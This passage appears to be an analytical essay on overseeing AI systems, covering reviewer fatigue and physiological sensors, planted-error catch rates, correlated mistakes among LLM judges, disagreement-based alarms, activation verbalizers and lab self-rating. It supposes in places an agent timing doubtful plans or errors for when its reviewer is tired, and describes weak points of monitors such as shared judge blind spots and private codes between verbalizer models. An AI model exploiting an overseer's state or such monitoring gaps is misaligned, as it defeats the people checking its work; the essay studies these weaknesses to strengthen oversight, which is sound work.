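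Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, but it may be very weak. Suppose a layperson's search finds nothing against a right answer 95% of the time and nothing against a wrong one 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio for an empty search is 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19, so it should raise her confidence from 75% to only 78%. If she finds a contradiction, her confidence should fall from 75% to 43%. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would, on average, become less confident in the wrong answers, measured on the log-odds scale that Recchia and colleagues used. The participants became more confident in them, so they must have given too much weight to what they found or failed to find.

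Half the participants also received research suggestions written by the same model, but these gave no overall benefit. Participants who received them answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for the others. The model itself was right 75% of the time, so anyone who had accepted every answer without research would have done about as well. With a more capable model, an overseer who accepted every answer would score even higher while still adding nothing. Recchia and colleagues caution that experts, or people using a more elaborate checking method, might do better.

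### What sensors can tell a supervisor

Overseers' own reports are unreliable and their mistakes are often discovered late, so researchers have looked for physical signs of failing attention. In *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*, Smith, Endsley and Clark (2025) tried to predict situation awareness, which means perceiving what matters in one's surroundings, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. The usual test is to freeze a simulation without warning, blank the screen and ask questions, which can't be done to an overseer during an emergency.

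In their study, 31 people operated a simulated flight deck for 24 minutes, with 12 interruptions. Each time, they answered 18 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a pump was on, whether the fuel in a tank was falling, and whether it would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds. Six sensors recorded electrical brain activity, blood oxygen in the brain, eye movements, heartbeat, breathing and sweating. The researchers used these recordings to predict the scores and tested their models on data they had set aside. They measured success with Q², which one can write as

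Q² = 1 − (squared errors of the predictions) / (squared errors from always guessing the average).

Perfect prediction gives 1, and a model no better than guessing the average gives 0.

| | One model using all sensors | Separate predictions combined |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Understanding | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| Anticipation | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Total score | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The signals contain information, since none of the 50 models the researchers fitted to shuffled scores did as well. But a Q² of 0.36 means the typical error is still 80% of what one would get by ignoring the sensors and guessing the average. Smith and colleagues accept that their results may not yet be useful for intervening in real work.

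Their results may also be too favourable. The models in the final test had been trained on other data from the same people, so they never had to predict a stranger's score. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so a test score could share some answers with the training scores. Shuffling the scores breaks this connection, so the comparison with shuffled scores doesn't show how much the overlap helped.

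Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded their participants' eyes and pulse. Across all the silent defects, participants made fewer eye fixations per minute when they succeeded than when they failed (147 against 167). But the 16 people who repaired one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute when they succeeded. A supervisor who applied the general pattern to one of them would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The smartwatch measures did not reliably distinguish success from failure.

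Pauses in typing were a better indicator. Participants spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect and 43% when they missed it. If the figures follow a normal curve, a randomly chosen success would show more pausing than a randomly chosen failure about 82% of the time. That is close to the polygraph's median of 86% in laboratory studies. Pausing probably reflects reading and thinking, but a reviewer can also pause without doing either, and would have a reason to if her employer started counting pauses.

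To calibrate any of these signals, researchers need to know how well a person was overseeing, and they can judge that only from her own report or her performance. Self-reports can miss a decline, so a sensor calibrated on the sleep-restricted volunteers' own ratings would have missed theirs. Performance is a better standard, but it covers only what somebody thought to test. Smith and colleagues used a bank of 91 questions, and a person who could answer all of them would have counted as fully aware even if she had missed something that no question covered. A sensor calibrated on her score would repeat that error.

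Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose estimating a person's mental load from data about their workplace. They imagine a sailor on a submarine who tracks nearby vessels, prepares weapons and also reviews an AI system's alerts about attacks on the ship's computer network. The submarine already records its depth, its manoeuvres and the vessels around it. Under their rules, the sailor's load counts as high if there is a torpedo in the water, more than 15 tracked vessels, or three manoeuvres in the past hour, while deep water indicates a low load. As the estimated load rises, the software shows her fewer low-value alerts and handles the rest itself. When the submarine is connected to outside networks, which makes an attack more likely, the software lowers its threshold for showing her alerts.

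The sailor doesn't have to wear electrodes, and other people can read and criticise the rules. But the rules estimate how much work the situation creates for whoever is on watch, which may be weak evidence of her state. A sailor who has slept badly for a week would still count as having attention to spare at four in the morning, in deep water with nothing nearby. Gaube and colleagues note that people are bad at monitoring passively for long periods, so she may be most likely to miss something during a quiet watch. Conklin and colleagues describe their central claim, that the surroundings predict how well people review, as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

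### An AI that judges its overseer

An AI system could interpret these signals more cheaply than a person watching every overseer. Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents" that would look for signs of failing oversight and alert or assist the user. The user would then be checking one AI system while another checked her. If she also had to decide whether the guardian was working properly, the checking would be circular, because the guardian's own verdict would be evidence that her judgement was sound.

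How much this matters depends on what the guardian has to detect. If it only looks for slow reactions, a fixed program with a cut-off is enough, and an engineer can test it separately. But the participants who missed the silent defects were mostly awake and busy. Dissanayake and colleagues had to know where the defect was to tell useful checks from useless ones, and even then two people who separately categorized a sample of the participants' actions agreed only 75% of the time. A guardian would have to work out what might be wrong with the code. The coding agent has just got that wrong, and a guardian built on the same model may well make the same mistake. It would then judge the faulty code correct and not object when the reviewer approved it.

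The verdict can also affect how much power the AI has. In the submarine proposal, the software decides more by itself when the sailor seems overloaded. If it overestimates her capacity, she may approve alerts she hasn't understood, and if it underestimates her, it may hide something she would have questioned. Conklin and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They require the software to save every alert it handles alone, so that someone can audit the decision to hide it. The software must also make the sailor review some cases periodically. An audit can expose a faulty rule, but it may come too late to stop an attack that the rule concealed.

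An agent could also exploit information about its overseer's state, for instance by submitting a doubtful plan when she is tired. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent's reports become more confident or easier to skim as signs of fatigue increase. An obvious precaution is to keep the readings from the agent, although it might still guess her state from how quickly she approves things. But they also suggest that an agent could adapt to its user's behaviour to avoid overloading her, which would require giving it some of the withheld information. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring the overseer is a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could use the data to evaluate her performance.

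### Counting the errors a reviewer catches

For common and familiar errors, a manager largely does not need to know a reviewer's state of mind. She can plant errors in the agent's work, as in other known-answer tests, and count how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of duties or more training. The number of silent defects that participants fixed, 28 of 71, is better evidence of the quality of their oversight than their pulse or their confidence.

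But the catch rate depends heavily on which errors she plants. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task and only 8% in another. If the manager had planted only errors like those in the refund task, she would have thought highly of reviewers who missed nearly all of the other kind. She can plant a wider variety, but only of errors that somebody has already thought of, and a new AI system may fail in ways that nobody has anticipated.

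Catch rates are also a poor guide to rare errors, because frequent planted errors may keep reviewers unusually alert, as with airport screeners. In Dissanayake's experiment, that alertness seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

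An average can also hide the moments when someone is unfit. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors when alert and 10% when drowsy, and is drowsy 5% of the time. Her average of 86% is all the manager needs to know if errors arrive at random. But if they arrive when she is drowsy, because of the hour or because the agent has learned when to submit them, she will catch only 10%. A measure of alertness adds information that the catch rate lacks, since a drowsy reviewer is likely to miss new kinds of error as well as familiar ones. As with the doctor's vigilance test, a good score is weaker evidence than a bad one, because an alert reviewer may still check the wrong thing.

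Some safeguards that Mitchell and colleagues propose don't require measuring the overseer's state. An employer can enforce breaks, divide long tasks into shifts, and make sure the reviewer doesn't benefit from approving the work. Another proposal is to have the reviewer record her own view before seeing the AI's. The participants in Recchia's experiment did this and still became more confident in wrong answers. Since all of them did it, we can't tell from the experiment whether it helped. People who know little about surgery also have few views of their own to record.

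Mitchell and colleagues also want reviewers to keep practising the work without AI, because they think that overseeing a system gradually erodes the skills needed to oversee it. Skill seemed to matter in Dissanayake's experiment, where the six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%. An employer can test whether a reviewer knows how to program before she starts, which is considerably easier than establishing whether she is paying attention while she is working.

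## AI systems as overseers

An employer who can't keep human reviewers attentive may give the reviewing to another AI system, which doesn't get tired. Many developers already use one language model, called a judge, to decide whether another's answer is correct or which of two answers is better, and some use the verdicts to train new models. The regress of competence arises again here, because somebody has to decide whether the judge is competent, and may want a third model to check it. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, considers such "infinite monitoring chains" inevitable when nobody knows the right answers and nobody wants to take the judges on trust.

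In some ways a model is much easier to examine than the night-shift doctor. Its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay the same between the test and the job unless somebody changes them. An engineer can copy them and run the copy on as many known-answer tests as she likes. The 300 or so tests needed to confirm a low miss rate could take an airport screener months, but a model can finish them in minutes. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) draws on 541,000 judgements by 21 models, far more than anyone could collect from psychiatrists. The engineer can also record every step of a model's computation, though she may not understand the record.

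These advantages have limits. Copies of a judge have the same faults, so asking a thousand copies is not equivalent to asking a thousand people. Good results on one task may not carry over to another, and in the 541,000 judgements some models' rankings changed by as many as 14 places between sets of questions. In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) had four small models judge whether AI responses complied with rules such as the EU's AI Act. Changing only the order of the questions lowered agreement with the correct answers by up to 25 percentage points, depending on the model. A model that can recognise a test may also do better on it than in ordinary use, like a laboratory that gives the proficiency sample to its best analyst.

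### What disagreement can prove

A manager without an answer key can still learn something about two judges' accuracy by comparing their judgments. Suppose they mark the same 100 answers as right or wrong and disagree about 20 of them. Exactly one judge is mistaken on each of those 20, so together they make at least 20 errors, and at least one of them makes 10 or more. That judge is at most 90% accurate. In general, if two judges disagree on a share *d* of the items, the less accurate one is right at most 1 − *d*/2 of the time.

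Corrada-Emmanuel calls this kind of test a no-knowledge alarm, because the manager doesn't need to understand the questions. She chooses a required accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible answer key would let every judge meet it. As long as each question has a right answer, there are no false alarms. But the alarm can't identify which judge is at fault, and that may depend on the answer key.

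If the two AI judges agree on all 100 answers they grade, an alarm that only compares their verdicts can't go off. Their verdicts can't rule out an answer key that makes both judges perfect, even though both could be wrong about every answer. This is still true if a third judge agrees with them.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, sets out the general method, which also covers questions with three or more possible answers. His example uses 25 pairs of chatbot answers. For each pair, GPT-4 and a group of researchers separately decided whether answer A was better, answer B was better, or the two tied. He reports that under any answer key, at least one grader would score no more than about 46% on at least one of the three kinds of pair, so an alarm set at 50% would go off. This appears to be a mistake, because the counts he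 published are compatible with the answer key in the last column here:

| Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Pairs | Possible right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 3 | A |
| B | B | 10 | B |
| Tie | Tie | 3 | Tie |
| Tie | A | 1 | A |
| A | B | 2 | B |
| Tie | B | 6 | B for four, tie for two |

With this key, grader 1 is right on 3 of the 4 pairs where A is better, 10 of the 16 where B is better, and all 5 ties. Grader 2 is right on every pair that has a better answer and on 3 of the 5 ties. Both score at least 60% on each kind of pair, so their disagreements don't prove that either falls below 50%.

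The simpler argument about total errors still works. The graders disagree on nine pairs, so they made at least nine errors between them, and at least one was right on no more than 20 of the 25. When Corrada-Emmanuel compared them with the majority view of human experts, they were right on only 14 and 15, so they must both have been wrong on at least six pairs. The limit of 20 was correct but much too high, because counting disagreements misses the errors that the graders shared.

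Dussert's framework refers a case to a person when the judges' scores differ widely, and treats the verdict as reliable, without human review, when the scores are close. On 49 test cases, the individual judges agreed with the correct answers between 51.5% and 69.1% of the time. If two judges are each right 60% of the time on yes-or-no questions and err independently, they agree on 52% of cases and are wrong in 31% of those. No person would review these shared errors. Their frequency could be measured by having people check a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

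### Judges that make the same mistakes

The 31% figure rests on the assumption that the judges err independently. But two language models may have learned from much of the same text, and if so, they could have learned the same mistakes. The same could be true of a judge and the model it is judging.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' mistakes are. Like kappa, its measure corrects for the agreement expected by chance, and it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

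Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models to difficult exam questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between mark and similarity averaged 0.84. Some of that correlation is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges, but it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

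This is roughly what one would expect if a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish the cause of the correlation. They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers.

Those models are now old, but more recent results point the same way. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested several groups of judges on 400 pairs of responses, where the task was to pick the better one. They estimated how many independent judges would carry as much information as each group, using the formula

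effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
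| Six leading models and the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three leading models in the second row made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding the five small models to the six leading ones roughly doubled the effective number and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%, although the three models in the second row were more accurate still by themselves. On a second set of questions, about safety, those three were right only 71% of the time, and their majority vote was 68.0% accurate, compared with 71.3% for the panel of all eleven models.

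Suppose two judges are each right 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 85% of pairs and be wrong in fewer than 1% of those. With a correlation of 0.56, they agree on 94% of pairs and are wrong in 5% of those. Since one judge alone is wrong 8% of the time, a second judge's agreement removes much less doubt than it seems to. Shared errors also make disagreement less useful for detecting mistakes. Independent judges would disagree on about 15% of pairs, which means the less accurate one can be right at most 93% of the time, close to the actual 92%. The correlated judges disagree on only about 6.5%, which lowers that limit only to 97%.

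*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found the same problem in a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. They were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, and so did keeping only the best model from each family.

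Some of these errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. But the nine judges were also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a test where the right answers were fixed in advance. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the panel of models. Kohli made that estimate by sampling the pooled answers as if all the people were interchangeable, so it can't account for habits that particular annotators share.

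It is less clear why the models err together. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds shared errors even between language models and another type of judge, and lists possible causes that its data can't separate, including similar training and overly literal reading of the marking criteria. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adds that two models may agree because both saw the test questions in training. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes the judges share. Someone has to supply the answers to those examples, so this chain of checks ends with people or another source that doesn't share the models' faults.

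Judges can also fail together when they all lack the information they need. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that looked up three passages about the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that they didn't contain the cost. A judge that received only this answer passed it all three times. When it also received the passages, it flagged the answer, because one of them gave a price per square foot. As with Ana and her stopwatch, even a skilled judge can't detect a difference that doesn't appear in the information it receives. On one set of test cases, the best judge without the source material scored 58.7% (guessing scores 50%), while the worst judge with it scored 77.5%.

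An extra level of checking can make a model's answers worse, since the model may replace something correct to satisfy a judge's mistaken objection. In an experiment by Kumar and colleagues, a model's answers met 84% of the requirements in its instructions. After the model revised them on the advice of a judge that hadn't received the instructions, the answers met only 70%. When the model was simply told to revise its answers, without a judge's advice, they met 87%.

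### Putting a model's internal state into words

An overseer might look inside the model instead of judging its answers. While a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which carry the information it uses to produce the next word. Several methods feed the activations of one model, the target, into a second model, the verbalizer, which describes them in ordinary language. These methods resemble the mind-reading instrument that Harnad imagined, except that the verbalizer's description may be plausible because of what it learned in training, not because it reflects the activations.

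*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two such methods, starting with questions researchers had previously used to evaluate verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. A model that received only the text, and no activations, matched or slightly outperformed the better method. Success on these questions therefore did not show whether the verbalizer had read the activations.

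They then trained a target model on biographies of invented people, so that it knew facts the verbalizer could not know:

1. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes about the names. The better method correctly reported the person's country 72% of the time.
2. In another, the researchers shuffled the facts among the people. The same method's score for country fell to 3%. The verbalizers' answers now matched the stereotypes better than they matched what the target had learned.
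3. In the last, both the names and the facts were made up. Both methods scored zero on all six kinds of fact.

A score of zero could also mean that the facts weren't present in the activations the researchers chose. But they also ran the experiment in reverse, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer and not to the target. A faithful description could not have contained these facts, yet the verbalizers gave answers that matched them between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so some of these were probably lucky guesses, but even a guess had to come from the verbalizer, because the target hadn't been taught the facts. The models were fairly small, and larger ones might do better.

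The polygraph examiners who had heard about a confession had a similar problem, because their scores reflected both the chart and what they already believed. One advantage of using a model as the interpreter is that researchers can control exactly what information it has beforehand.

#### Turning the description back into numbers

Natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, include a check that doesn't require anyone to know what the activations mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how developers adapt two copies of the target model. One copy turns an activation into a description, and the other, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from the description alone. If the reconstruction is close to the original, the description must have carried information about it.

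A description can identify an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compared how well different descriptions let the reconstructor recover an activation. The true description beat descriptions of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But when the rival was a fluent description of the same activation with one, two or four claims made false, the true one won only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Changing a single word moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, but the reconstruction was already 22 degrees away from the real activation, so the effect of a false detail is easily lost in the reconstructor's ordinary error.

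The two copies also train together, so they can develop conventions that a human reader doesn't know about. A phrase may help the reconstructor even if it is false. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) calls this a private code, and exposes it by giving the description to an evaluator that never trained with the verbalizer. This resembles Wheeler's use of a second compiler, because a convention between two programs doesn't help a third program with a different origin.

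More training on the reconstruction test doesn't necessarily help. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) followed three models during training and found that invented details increased as reconstruction improved, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.96. The descriptions also carried more useful information, so an overseer would get more of both. Whether training can add the useful information without the invented details remains an open question.

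*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between two models to reduce invention. The first uses an activation from the target model to reconstruct the text the target was reading, without access to the questions that will be asked about it. The second answers those questions from the reconstructed text alone. If an answer is wrong, a person can check the text to see whether the information was missing or the second model misread it. With one target model, this raised the score for recovering the general meaning from 0.45 with the best earlier method to 0.63, and the score for details from 0.53 to 0.62.

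Those figures need some caution because the model that judged the main test also supplied the rewards in training, so training may have fitted the reconstructions to what that judge scores highly. The share of outputs consisting largely of repeated phrases rose from 1.5% to 37%. Zhao and colleagues used a different judge for some further cases, and their method still did better, inventing patients' names far less often. The method's accuracy is also easier to measure because the right answer is a text the researchers already have. An overseer usually has that text too, and would rather know what the target has concluded from it.

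Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithfulness from monitorability. Written reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and a behaviour is monitorable if someone can detect it from the reasoning or the answer. They argue that evidence for one doesn't establish the other. In one of their studies, a jury of three models assessed analyses of possible security flaws, with the code and the correct answer supplied. The jury put 42% of the analyses in the right category, less than the 53% it would have scored by always choosing the most common category. Two human experts with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was not impossible. More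 faithful reasoning would not have helped the jury, because it already had the correct answer and still misjudged most of the analyses.

### Laboratories that rate their own models

Companies face the same question about their own reports. In September 2026, Anthropic published a post on measuring the pace of AI development that included an index of the share of its AI research led by its model Claude under human supervision. Anthropic put that share at 26% in August, up from less than 1% in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings.

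Using an AI rater lets Anthropic classify far more work than people could, but adds little independent support. A rater that misunderstands what leading a project involves may make the same mistake about every project. Goel's result is a reason to worry when models rate similar models, although it comes from marking exam answers, which is a different task, and the bias here could go either way. A constant bias would affect the trend less than the level, and only a large change in the rater's standards would turn 1% into 26%. But if the rater changed between February and August, that could explain some of the rise.

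People could test the index by classifying a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. With 200 pieces of work, their estimate of the share would usually be within about six percentage points of the result they would get by classifying everything. They would also learn which kinds of work they and the models classify differently, and whether they disagree among themselves about what counts as leading.

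Outside evaluators who work inside a laboratory could do this and more, because they can ask for records that a published report leaves out and choose which cases to examine. They are also less likely to share the insiders' mistakes, just as the other hospital would be less likely to repeat the mistakes of the power station's own doctors. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, proposed such evaluators in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) and committed his company to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had made the same pledge for OpenAI.

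How much of that value remains depends partly on who pays the evaluators and who can dismiss them, as with Murrie's forensic experts. The evaluators also need to be able to publish unwelcome findings. If the laboratory decides which records they receive, they will be like Kumar's judge without the passages, and may approve a report that one missing document would contradict.

Evaluators will probably also need AI to read the records, since no small team can read everything that thousands of agents write. If they use the laboratory's own model, its faults will also affect their check. Another company's model may not help much. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading AI judges from different companies, and 0.40 between judges that all came from Google's Gemini family. The evaluators would do better to read a random sample themselves, including cases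 the model had passed.
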